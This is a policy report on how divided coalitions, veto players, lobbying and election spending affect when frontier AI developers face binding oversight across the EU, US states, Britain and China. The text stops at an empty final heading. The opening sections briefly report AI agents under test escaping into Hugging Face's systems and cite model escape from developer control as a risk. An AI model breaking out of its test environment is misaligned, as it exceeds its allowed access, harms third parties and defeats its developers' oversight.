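# How divided coalitions and weak governments affect when frontier AI developers come under oversight

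## What counts as oversight of a frontier AI developer, and when does it begin?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial-intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. Few companies do this. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. It also names Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China as competitors. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have placed frontier developers under binding oversight, meaning legal duties that a public authority can enforce. Britain promised a law in 2024 but has not yet introduced a bill. Canada introduced a bill, but it did not pass. The United States Congress has several proposals under consideration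 but has passed none.

A government could regulate how people use a developer's models instead of regulating the developer itself. A medical regulator would oversee AI in diagnosis, for example, and a financial regulator would oversee AI in lending. British ministers settled on this approach. In January 2026, they asked 19 existing regulators to publish plans for handling AI in their own fields, according to *Passing The Buck*, an article in the newsletter AI Central.

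Regulation of uses works badly, though, for a danger that arises before anyone has bought the product. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. No bank or hospital was using those agents, so there was no user for a sector regulator to regulate. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that British MPs also heard that some models can't be reliably recalled after release, once copies have spread, and that their committee wants safeguards to apply while a company is still developing a system.

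A law on frontier AI developers has to define which companies it covers. The standard "at or near the highest level" shifts as models improve, and companies' lawyers need a fixed number. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. California sets its threshold at 10^26 and applies its fuller duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework behind it as covering companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A fixed threshold that covers three companies today may cover thirty in a few years, or miss a cheaper model that is just as capable.

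### Degrees of oversight

The weakest arrangement is a voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026 several large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, internal teams to check them, third-party auditors and review by an independent board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, though missing either deadline would not break the law.

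A disclosure duty goes further. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and its attorney general can seek penalties against those that do not. The state does not tell developers how safe a model must be. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that disclosure is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

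An outside audit adds a check on whether the published account is true. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual independent audits of compliance, starting in 2028.

In government testing, a public body examines the model itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has a strong reputation for this work but no legal right to access the models. That mattered in 2026, when the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing American frontier models. By October the institute was testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports. British law played no part in either the block or the return to testing.

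The strongest oversight power is the power to block a model's release or order its withdrawal. The EU's AI Office, the European Commission unit responsible for general-purpose models, can now order recalls. Three proposals in Congress, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would create a comparable power in the United States. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a model that looks unacceptably dangerous. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

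A power to block can also be very narrow. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

How closely an outsider examines a company is separate from how much legal force backs the examination. The White House accord provides for outside auditors and California's disclosure duty does not, but only California can take a developer to court for ignoring its requirements. In this report, "binding oversight" means only arrangements that are legally enforceable in this way.

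One American episode does not fit the definition well. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced them out of public access. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing, but a White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

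The decision had real force, since it cut a company off from its customers. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have set up a licensing system without statutory authority. The next developer could not look up what it had to do. The episode was therefore a binding intervention but not a system of oversight. If it is counted as oversight, American federal control dates from June 2026.

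### Five dates

The start of regulation can be dated from at least five events: a politician promises a law, someone introduces a bill, the legislature adopts it, the law enters into force, or enforcement begins. Entry into force makes the act part of the country's law, though particular duties may start later. First enforcement can mean either the day an authority gains the power to act against a breach or the later day when it first uses that power.

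The EU took seven years to go from a promise of AI legislation to the power to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models. Ursula von der Leyen made the promise in July 2019, as the candidate to lead the European Commission. The Commission published its bill 21 months later, in April 2021, and member governments gave the AI Act their final approval after another 37 months, in May 2024. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The AI Office did not gain its powers to enforce those duties until 2 August 2026.

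Even that figure depends on the starting date, and the same law can look slow or rather quick. The 2021 bill had no chapter on general-purpose models; lawmakers added one during the negotiations. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made such models a political subject, and the EU adopted rules for their developers about 18 months later.

**Main measure in each jurisdiction, as of early December 2026**

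| Jurisdiction and measure | Promise | Bill | Adoption | Entry into force | Enforcement possible | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | July 2019 | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | August 2026 (general-purpose models) | Frontier developers and AI in general |
| California: SB 53 | September 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | Frontier developers |
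| New York: RAISE Act | — | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Frontier developers |
| Illinois: frontier AI law | — | 2025–26 session | By October 2026 | 2028 for audits | 2028 for audits | Frontier developers |
| US federal level | December 2025 | Several, 2025–26 | — | — | — | No statute |
| Britain | July 2024 | — | — | — | — | No statute |
| Canada: AI and Data Act | — | June 2022; lapsed January 2025 | — | — | — | Would have covered AI in general |
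| South Korea: AI Basic Act | — | 2024 | December 2024 | January 2026 | Fines from January 2027 at the earliest | AI in general, with a duty for the largest models |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | — | February 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025; in full September 2025 | No penalties | AI in general |
| China: generative AI measures | — | April 2023 (draft) | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | AI in general |

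*A dash means that the step has not happened or, under "Promise", that there is no single dated promise to count from.*

The last column matters as much as the dates, because the laws differ in whom they bind and what they require. China had enforceable rules three years before the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. But those rules apply to a frontier developer only once it offers generative AI to the public, and they don't cover models it keeps in-house. South Korea's act is mostly about AI in general, but it includes safety duties for models above a computing threshold. Under Japan's act, companies are expected to cooperate but face no penalty if they decline.

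Britain is amending a cyber-security bill so that the government can gather information after an AI agent causes an incident through "loss of oversight or control" (quoted in Miller, *Cyber security*). When ministers set out their plans in October, a policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

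The promises also differ in kind. Britain promised to place requirements on the companies that build the most powerful models. The American promise comes from an order of 11 December 2025, which told White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal framework. Morrison Foerster (2025) explain that the order was meant to scale back state regulation and that the framework was to bring preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same subject. Delay in the United States therefore postpones preemption, whereas delay in Britain postpones new requirements on developers.

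A table of first dates also doesn't show whether a government later withdrew the oversight. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report on their largest training runs. His successor rescinded it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so the binding federal duty lasted less than 15 months.

### Four explanations and a rival

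Political scientists have several explanations for why a law that many people say they want does not pass. One is entrenched interests, organised groups that benefit from the status quo (the rules that stay in force if nobody agrees on new ones) and have the means to defend it. Another is the number of veto players, the people, parties or institutions that must agree to a change in the law. On this view, delay grows with coalition fragmentation, the division of a governing majority among parties or factions with different aims. A third is government instability, a high chance that the cabinet or its leader will go before a planned law passes. This can kill a bill or leave it with a caretaker government, which stays in office after losing its mandate and by custom avoids major new policy. The last explanation concerns bureaucratic continuity. A plan may survive a change of ministers if staff,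 expertise and mandate survive too.

A competing claim is that regulation comes only after an external shock, a sudden and visible event outside ordinary politics that changes what politicians think they must do. Such a shock may open a policy window, a short period in which a stuck proposal can pass. If this claim is right, the four explanations describe the years without a shock, and the timing of laws depends mainly on when something goes wrong.

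### Late by what measure?

The fairest and easiest way to judge whether a government is late is to compare what it has done with what it promised. Britain is late by this standard. It has gone 29 months without a bill since July 2024, and a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, does not expect the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its bills, before late 2027. The government has meanwhile decided to seek international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). However, this standard favours governments that promise little, such as Japan, which cannot be late because it never promised binding rules for frontier developers.

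A stricter test is whether oversight keeps pace with AI capabilities. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after passage, and Hashim and colleagues call this delay the Act's biggest problem. In 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face came only about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, which had unusual hacking abilities. Every government in the table is probably late by this standard, so it does little to distinguish them.

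Whether the EU or California regulated first depends on which date is used. The EU adopted its law 16 months before California did, but California could enforce its own seven months before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

### What ten cases can bear

Ten jurisdictions are very few for testing an explanation. Suppose that five had few veto players and five had many, and that four of the first group had passed a law but only two of the second. If the six laws were distributed at random among the ten jurisdictions, a gap at least that large in the expected direction would still appear in 55 of the 210 possible arrangements, or about one in four. This also tests only one explanation. Four explanations and a shock, each either present or absent, make 32 combinations, and ten jurisdictions can cover at most ten of them.

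The cases are not independent either. Three are states within a fourth case. Legislators copy each other's texts, the same few companies lobby in several capitals, and news of the Hugging Face break-in reached those capitals at the same time. Possible causes can also change together within a single case. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress while a Republican held the White House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will add pressure for AI laws but that divided government will make their passage less certain. If a federal law passes in 2027, the election, the incidents and the bargaining will all be plausible causes. If none does, one may still pass in 2028. For both Congress and Britain, the table can record only that the wait continues.

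The EU's case is enough to show that having many veto players does not always put a jurisdiction last. The EU had to find agreement among 27 governments and an elected parliament, yet it passed a statute with duties for frontier developers before any other legislature in the table did. China's measures and President Biden's order came sooner, but neither needed a legislature's vote. It is harder to establish whether having many veto players usually causes delay. That requires evidence from inside each case of who held up which clause and when, as well as comparisons in which much else is the same. California's legislature and Congress dealt with the same companies in the same years, so a difference between them is stronger evidence than a difference between Seoul and Ottawa.

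## Why would more parties to an agreement mean later rules?

The political scientist George Tsebelis based a theory of policy change on "veto players", the actors whose consent a new law needs. In a parliamentary democracy, these are for practical purposes the parties in government (Tsebelis 1999, *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*). A second chamber of parliament also counts if it can block a bill and the opposition controls it. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are all veto players.

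Each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and it likes other policies less the further they are from that point. It will accept a proposal only if it likes the proposal at least as much as the current rules. A law can therefore pass only if it falls within the range of policies that every veto player accepts. Each additional veto player adds a condition, so the range can shrink or stay the same but cannot grow.

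### Five parties on one scale

A hypothetical scale of AI regulation runs from 0, where developers have no duties, to 10, where the state must approve every model. The existing rules stand at 2, and the three governing parties prefer 4, 6 and 9. Each party would accept any law that is at least as close to its preference as the existing rules are. The party at 4 would therefore accept anything from 2 to 6, and the parties at 6 and 9 would accept anything from 2 to 10. All three can agree on any law between 2 and 6.

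Suppose the coalition also needs a party whose ideal point is 2.5. That party won't accept anything above 3, because it would be further from its ideal than the existing rules are, so the range narrows to between 2 and 3. Now add a party at 1, which finds the existing rules too strict. It would refuse anything above 2, and the other four would refuse anything below 2. No new law can pass, although four of the five parties want stricter rules.

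**What each party would accept**

| Party's ideal point | If the existing rules have an effect of 2 | If their effect has fallen to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 2.5 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 to 6 | 0 to 8 |
| 6 | 2 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 9 | 2 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| All five | Only the status quo | 0 to 2 |

The distance between the parties mattered more in this example than their number. If the two new parties had stood at 5 and 7, the range would have stayed at 2 to 6, because the party at 4 already set a tighter limit than either of them. Tsebelis calls such players absorbed. Seven parties spread between 5 and 9 could agree on anything up to 8, while two parties at 1 and 9 could agree on nothing. The number of parties is therefore a rough substitute for how far the most reluctant party stands from the others. This is one reason why the EU's 27 governments were not bound to be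 slower than a divided coalition of three.

AI complicates the example because the status quo can shift without any change in the law, as when cheaper models fall below a fixed computing threshold. Suppose that more capable models reduce the real effect of the existing rules from 2 to 0. The party at 1 now finds the rules too loose and would accept anything up to 2, which is as far above its ideal as 0 is below. The other four would accept at least as much, so all five can agree on something between 0 and 2.

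Such a deal can at most restore the old level of control, and by then the models are more capable than the ones the old rules were written for. The rules must also lose more than half their force before any repair can pass, because the party at 1 does not want to tighten them while their real effect is between 1 and 2. If the most reluctant party wanted no rules at all, it would not agree to tighten them even after they had lost all effect.

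### Why parties wait when a deal exists

Tsebelis's theory explains why some laws cannot pass, but even a law that every party would accept may take years. The parties at 4, 6 and 9 would all accept any law between 2 and 6. Within that range, the party at 4 prefers 4 and the party at 9 prefers 6, so each has a reason to hold out in the hope that the other gives in.

Game theorists call this a war of attrition, after a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, used it to explain why governments put off closing budget deficits that everyone agrees they must close. In France, Germany and Italy after the First World War, the parties fought over who would pay. The right wanted proportional income taxes and indirect taxes, while the left wanted levies on capital and more progressive income taxes.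 Alesina and Drazen note that Raymond Poincaré's successful French programme of 1926 closely resembled the one that had failed in 1924, but by then the right had consolidated its power. Britain settled its post-war budget quickly because the Conservatives were already dominant.

In a simplified version with two parties, the length of the wait depends on the stakes. Let *c* be a party's loss from each month without a law, and *G* its gain if the other side yields first. Both sides know *c* and *G*. A party should wait another month if the chance that its rival yields in that month, multiplied by *G*, is greater than *c*, and give in now if it is less. Each party is indifferent between waiting and giving in only when its rival concedes at a rate of *c*/*G* a month.

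With *c* = 1 and *G* = 10, each side concedes at a rate of 0.1 a month. A concession by either side ends the dispute, so the combined rate is 0.2 and agreement takes 1/0.2 = 5 months on average, though 9% of disputes last more than a year. If delay is twice as harmful, so that *c* = 2, the average falls to 2.5 months and fewer than 1% of disputes last more than a year.

More parties lengthen the wait, though not in proportion. Suppose a law can pass once any one of five parties gives way. Each can hope that one of the other four will do it, so each is slower to give in. With *c* = 1 and *G* = 10, the average wait rises from 5 months with two parties to 8 months with five.

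These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how much a month without an AI law harms a governing party. The calculation also assumes that neither side can prove it will never yield. If one could, the other would give in at once.

In Alesina and Drazen's own model, each side knows how much delay hurts itself but not how much it hurts its rival. As time passes without a concession, each side learns that delay hurts its rival less than it might have, and eventually the side that suffers more gives in. This uncertainty causes the delay in their model. If everyone knew which side would suffer more, that side would concede immediately.

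In their model, the delay also depends on how much of the burden falls on the loser. If the two sides split the burden equally, nobody gains by waiting and they settle at once. The more lopsided the split, the longer they hold out. Alesina and Drazen treat a lopsided split as a sign of a polarised society and argue that any policy change with large winners and losers can set off the same contest. AI oversight seems to be such a change. One party may want developers to pay for outside audits while another wants the taxpayer to fund government testing, even if both want somebody to examine the models.

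If the model holds for AI, anything that makes it easier to go without a law should prolong the wait for one. Alesina and Drazen give the example of indexation, which protects incomes from inflation and so lets a country postpone reform. Voluntary commitments such as the White House accord might have the same effect, although they might also bring a law sooner by showing companies that audits are affordable. An external shock would shorten the wait by raising *c*. But Alesina and Drazen are sceptical of explanations that rely on shocks alone, because countries often fail to act when the shock arrives and act later, when external conditions have changed little.

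### What happened to real bills

With so few AI laws to compare, the evidence comes from labour law, welfare and ordinary government business, mostly in western Europe.

Tsebelis studied laws on working time and working conditions. He expected governments to pass fewer significant laws if they contained more parties or parties that were further apart politically, and more if they lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors. The data supported these expectations. However, he counted laws and did not measure how long each took to pass, and a country that passes few significant laws may still pass each one promptly.

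In *The Government Agenda in Parliamentary Democracies*, Martin (2004) examined the timing of more than 800 government bills from four European democracies. Coalitions tended to start with issues that appealed to all partners and postpone those that did not. An AI bill that divides the partners can therefore wait behind less contentious bills without any party vetoing it.

Once a divisive bill does reach parliament, the coalition partners rewrite it. Martin and Vanberg (2005), in *Coalition Policymaking and Legislative Review*, explain this with a model in which a minister drafts a bill and a partner party can correct it, though doing so takes effort. Suppose the minister's party is at 2 on a policy scale, the partner is at 8 and their agreed compromise is 5. Suppose also that the partner will make a correction only if it gains more than one point. The minister can write a draft at 4, which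 the partner will leave alone, or a draft at 2, which pleases the party's own voters but which the partner will change to a 5. The wider the gap between the parties, the more tempting it is for the minister to write a draft at the party's own position.

Martin and Vanberg then followed 336 government bills in Germany and the Netherlands between 1982 and 1994, and counted how many articles parliament changed, added or deleted. They took the parties' positions from an expert survey. When division within the coalition was one standard deviation greater, parliament made about 30% more changes. The distance between the minister and the opposition made no detectable difference, so the disagreements that mattered were inside the government.

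More amendments do not necessarily mean a longer wait. But Däubler's *Veto Players and Welfare State Change* (2008) reports that an earlier study by the same two researchers found that divisive bills also took longer to pass. Däubler's own results are less favourable to the theory and probably the most useful for AI. He measured the time from introduction to adoption for 341 bills on pensions, family benefits and other social entitlements, introduced in Belgium, Germany and Britain between 1987 and 2003.

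Of these bills, those from governing parties' members or groups in parliament took longer, and were less likely to pass, when the government contained more parties or parties that were further apart. An opposition-controlled second chamber also held them up, but only when the bill needed its approval. None of this affected cabinet bills. About 96% of cabinet bills passed, compared with 25% of the others.

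Däubler's explanation is that ministers settle their disagreements before they introduce a bill. If he is right, much of the delay comes before the period his data cover. A comparison of AI laws by the time from bill to adoption would also miss this delay, and it would exclude Britain, which has no bill.

Däubler also tested a situation close to the decaying status quo in the worked example. Ageing populations were making existing pension rules harder to sustain, whatever the parties wanted. He expected reforms under this pressure to pass faster if the most left-wing governing party, which had the most reason to resist cuts, was further to the right. He found no such effect, for cabinet bills or for other bills. The worked example is therefore probably too simple, because a decaying status quo may make a deal possible without the reluctant party's position being a good predictor of when it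 will come.

Recent research on coalitions has turned to the period before a bill is introduced. König, Lu and Silva (2025), in *Learning to Govern Together in Representative Democracy*, argue that ministers begin a term without knowing whether their coalition partners will cooperate. A partner can call hearings, invite experts and delay votes, all of which can make the minister look incompetent. A minister whose partners do this to early bills learns to introduce the next ones later. Waiting is also risky, because the term may end before the bill passes.

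The book extends a 2022 article by König, Lin and colleagues, *Agenda Control and Timing of Bill Initiation*, which used more than 25,000 bills from 11 European countries. It found that ministers whose earlier bills had faced more scrutiny introduced later ones further into the term. Ohara and Hepplewhite reproduced the main results but found that the models did not hold on British data, perhaps because Britain has rarely had a coalition. The book adds that, in most of its tests, the experience of all of a party's ministers predicts timing better than that of one minister alone. A fight over pensions could therefore delay an AI bill from a different ministry held by the same party.

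### Unmeasured preferences, trades and promises

All these studies depend on knowing what parties want, which is hard to measure. Däubler complains that much of the research on welfare reform counts the points at which someone could block a law, treats them all alike and ignores what the people there prefer. Expert surveys can be circular, because if experts judge a party's position from its behaviour, researchers cannot then use that position to explain the same behaviour. Martin and Vanberg accept this but think it matters less in their study, since few experts would have known how parliament amended individual bills.

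The difficulty is greater for frontier AI because few parties had a stated position on it before 2023, and some have since split over it. Researchers can still look for evidence that predates the outcome, such as a party's consultation response or its first set of amendments. They should not infer that a party was opposed just because the law was late.

Parties also bargain over more than one subject. In the worked example, a law at 4 would leave the party at 1 two points worse off than the existing rules do. It would still agree if the others offered it something worth more than two points on taxes or farming. Trades like this can win agreement to a law that looks impossible on a single scale. But they take time to arrange, and the party that gives way first has to trust the others to deliver later. Martin's results suggest that coalitions often prefer to postpone the subjects they disagree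 on.

Coalition agreements are a more serious problem for the theory. Parties that govern together usually write down at the start what they will do, and a three-party government with a written programme may be more committed to acting than a single party with a vague manifesto. König, Lu and Silva report that Angela Merkel's last coalition in Germany carried out about 80% of the pledges in its agreement. Coalition partners can also monitor each other's work. Martin and Vanberg found about 27% fewer changes to bills from ministries where the partner party had a junior minister, presumably because the two sides had dealt with more of their disagreements earlier.

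Even a pledge in a coalition agreement can be delayed. König, Lin and colleagues describe how a motorway toll for cars, included in Germany's 2013 agreement, became stuck in lengthy scrutiny. An agreement also covers only what the parties can foresee. The three parties that took office under Olaf Scholz presented theirs in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. Such an agreement can commit a government to act on issues it already knows about, but AI may change halfway through the term.

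### One ruling party in China

If delay depended mainly on the number of parties that must agree, China should regulate quickly, and it did so with generative AI. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, took its rules from draft to entry into force in only four months. Six other agencies joined it in issuing the final version.

China still has no comprehensive AI law, although the State Council, its cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plan for 2023. The same party ruled throughout, so the number of parties cannot explain why one measure took four months and the other has taken more than three years.

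One possible explanation is that the ruling party contains several veto players. Seven agencies could issue narrow rules under China's existing data and cyber-security laws. A general law would have to settle which ministry is in charge of what, and each could lose authority. The generative AI rules show some signs of bargaining. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data were accurate, whereas the final version requires them to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

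China's leaders may also see little need for a general law while agency rules give them most of the control they want. In terms of the worked example, a single veto player whose ideal point is 2 will not change rules that are already at 2.

Tsebelis's theory is consistent with both explanations, so China is a weak test of it. An analyst who finds hidden veto players whenever a one-party government is slow, and none whenever it is quick, will never find evidence against the theory. To test it, someone would have to show which agency objected and to what, using evidence other than the delay itself. Little evidence of this kind from inside the Chinese government is public.

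The theory is more reliable when it predicts that a law will be blocked. Parties that want to change the status quo in opposite directions cannot agree on a change unless they trade concessions on something else. A single party can change it alone but may not want to, or may have other priorities. Britain's Labour government, for example, has a large majority in the House of Commons but still has no AI bill. A government that can make a rule without anyone else's consent can also drop it that way, as the short life of President Biden's reporting duty showed.

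## Who gains from delay, and how do they obtain it?

A government with enough votes to pass a law may still put it off if the people it would burden oppose it more loudly than the people it would benefit support it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why this can happen even when the beneficiaries far outnumber the objectors. People receive a public benefit whether or not they helped to win it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. That temptation is weakest in small groups whose members each have a lot at stake.

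Suppose a safety rule would cost each of three developers $1 billion a year and would be worth $30 a year to each of 330 million people. The public would gain about $9.9 billion a year, more than three times what the industry would lose. Suppose also that one developer can run a $10 million campaign that lowers the rule's chance of passing this year by two percentage points. The campaign saves that developer an expected $20 million, so it is worth running even if the other two contribute nothing. Each member of the public loses an expected 60 cents, and hardly anyone would contact a legislator over so small an amount. The developer gains even if the rule eventually passes, because each year of delay saves it another $1 billion.

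George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation, for example when a licence keeps new competitors out, and that they give politicians votes and money in return. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson covered both industry support for regulation and industry opposition to it by asking whether a policy's costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

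**Wilson's four kinds of politics, with examples from AI**

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: publishers against developers over copyright | Entrepreneurial politics: safety duties on frontier developers |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics: a federal law that cancels state rules and puts little in their place | Majoritarian politics: taxpayer-funded testing of models |

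Safety duties for frontier developers are a case of what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. He thought such laws could pass, but usually only if a skilled politician or campaigner got the public to care. Two state legislators have played this role for AI: Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act.

### Public attention and private investment

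Business loses some of its influence over regulation when voters pay attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because few voters followed the subject and politicians deferred to the managers' expertise. Managers had much less influence over rules on executive pay, a subject that angered voters. If AI follows the same pattern, developers should lose influence as AI becomes more prominent, though mainly over the issues that the public follows.

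A company can also influence a government without lobbying it. Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that officials who want jobs and growth avoid policies that might drive investment away, even if no company has threatened to leave. Political scientists call this influence structural power. In 2023, French and German ministers tried to spare their countries' young AI companies from parts of the EU's AI Act. More money is at stake now. Anthropic's planned share sale values the company at between $1.26 trillion and $1.41 trillion, according to CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026).

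Structural power is hard to measure, because an official who quietly drops an idea leaves no record of it. It is also weaker if voters do not want the investment. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

### Lobbying and expertise

Lobbying is easier to track because American companies have to report what they spend on it. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the Washington watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. But Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) adds up the companies' filings and gets only $5.79 million: $2.15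 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, but that does not obviously explain a $1.7 million difference between totals from the same filings. The lower total is probably safer, since UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) gives nearly the same figure as Infobae for each company.

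OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying in the first half of the year and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Third-quarter spending brought their nine-month totals to $3.75 million and $5.64 million. Older technology companies spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

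These sums are tiny compared with the companies' income. CzechCrunch puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, so Anthropic spent about 12 cents on federal lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue, and OpenAI about 15 cents. If a few million dollars reliably bought a delay worth billions, both would presumably spend far more. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder made a similar argument about campaign contributions in *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that declared spending does not show that a company changed any decision, or even which side of a bill it was on.

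Lobbyists do some of the work that legislators have no time for. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help politicians who already agree with them, by supplying research and draft text. Frontier AI suits this kind of lobbying because members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, by a count that POGO cites, and the developers know more than anyone in Congress about how their models behave. Anthropic's draft federal bill is an example of such help. OpenAI has discussed cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and safety oversight with Congress, the White House and several federal agencies, according to UA.News.

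Expert help can make a law better or weaker, and a legislature without its own experts may not be able to tell which. A public testing body with a right of access to the models would let legislators check what companies tell them.

### The argument about China

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how groups that want lighter rules argue that 50 different state regimes would give China an advantage. Some of their election advertisements did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found advertisements funded by the AI industry that referred only to investing in technology to "defeat China".

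The argument that regulation would set American developers back against Chinese competitors is stronger for some rules than for others. Having to wait for government approval before every release could delay an American developer by months while a Chinese competitor faced no such delay, but having to publish a safety framework would delay it very little. China also regulates AI, and has had enforceable rules for generative AI since 2023.

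The "beat China" argument may also work better on officials than on voters. After the midterms, Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said it had not resonated in places where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026).

### Election money

The industry's most visible spending in 2026 went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI network opposed to strict rules, began in August 2025 and supports light national regulation that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Stan. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors.

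Public First started a few months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

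**The two main AI networks in the 2026 midterms**

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

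Leading the Future had announced $140 million, but its known spending plus the roughly $20 million it had left total little more than half that amount. Some promised money never arrived. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again.

Their most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores was a candidate. He had written a strict state law, and Leading the Future wanted his defeat to deter other legislators from doing the same. Bores finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry kept one critic out of Congress without gaining a supporter there.

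In the general election, Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Two of the candidates Public First backed, Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, won House seats. Both had written AI laws in their states.

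### What the wins and losses show

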